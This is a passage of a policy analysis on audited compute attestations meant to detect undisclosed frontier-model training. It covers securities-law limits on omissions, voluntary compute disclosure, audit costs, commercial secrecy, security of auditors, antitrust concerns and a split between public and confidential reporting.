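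Securities law also protects investors, but it covers omissions poorly. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not breach Rule 10b-5(b), a central anti-fraud rule. Investors need to point to a statement that the omission made misleading. A developer that left out the colocation hall might therefore be safe if it made no comment, but not if it claimed to have used no other compute. This is a strong legal reason to insist on the explicit claim in the rewritten attestation. Investors would still have to show that the omission mattered to them, and an undisclosed model might alarm a regulator without affecting the share price.

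Amodei's proposal would also leave developers liable for harm under ordinary civil law even if they followed the new safety rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This would help people injured by an undisclosed model only if they could find out that the model existed.

IFP wants developers to publish how they divide their compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning, other research and customer services, but opposes requiring this by law. It would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how models should behave. Voluntary figures may be enough for IFP's main purpose, which is to help outsiders understand how quickly AI is automating its own development. They are much less useful for detecting undisclosed training, because a company with something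 to hide can choose not to publish. A breakdown in percentages would also omit the company's total compute, which readers need to tell whether any chips are missing.

### Cost and commercial secrecy

The largest developers could afford a full audit. If 40 auditors each spent 500 hours a quarter on the invented developer, at an assumed $300 an hour, the bill would be $6 million, or about 0.3 per cent of the rental value of its chips. The developer's own engineers would also have to spend time on the audit.

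The same work would be a greater burden for a company with 5,000 H100s, whose chips would cost about $22 million a quarter to rent. However, 5,000 H100s can't perform 10^26 operations in 90 days even at their full 8-bit speed. An auditor could therefore rule out a run of that size within a quarter just by confirming the size of the company's inventory, without checking the job logs.

A more serious objection is that the rewritten attestation would show competitors how many chips the developer has, where it gets them and how many it has yet to install. IFP considers such concerns manageable, except for new breakthroughs, because it thinks the public interest in what these companies do outweighs the commercial sensitivity. The site figures in an attestation are closer to business plans than to breakthroughs, but a developer negotiating for more chips would have good reason to keep those figures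 private.

Attackers can target the auditor too. METR has reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models this year and later probed its public systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An auditor holding several developers' chip counts and job records would be a more attractive target, so auditors should leave as much of the evidence as possible on the developers' premises.

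Developers may also hesitate to exchange figures with one another. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that American antitrust law could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. A developer that reports separately to an auditor or regulator doesn't have to give its rivals detailed data on its capacity.

The developer could publish a shorter version of the attestation and give the regulator the site list and reconciliation in confidence. The public version would need to keep the claim about undisclosed training, the ceiling of 8.5 × 10^25 operations and the assumptions behind it, the dates, the level of assurance, and the auditor's confirmation that the inventory covered the whole company. Readers could then judge how large a training run the audit might have missed, without learning how many chips were in each hall.
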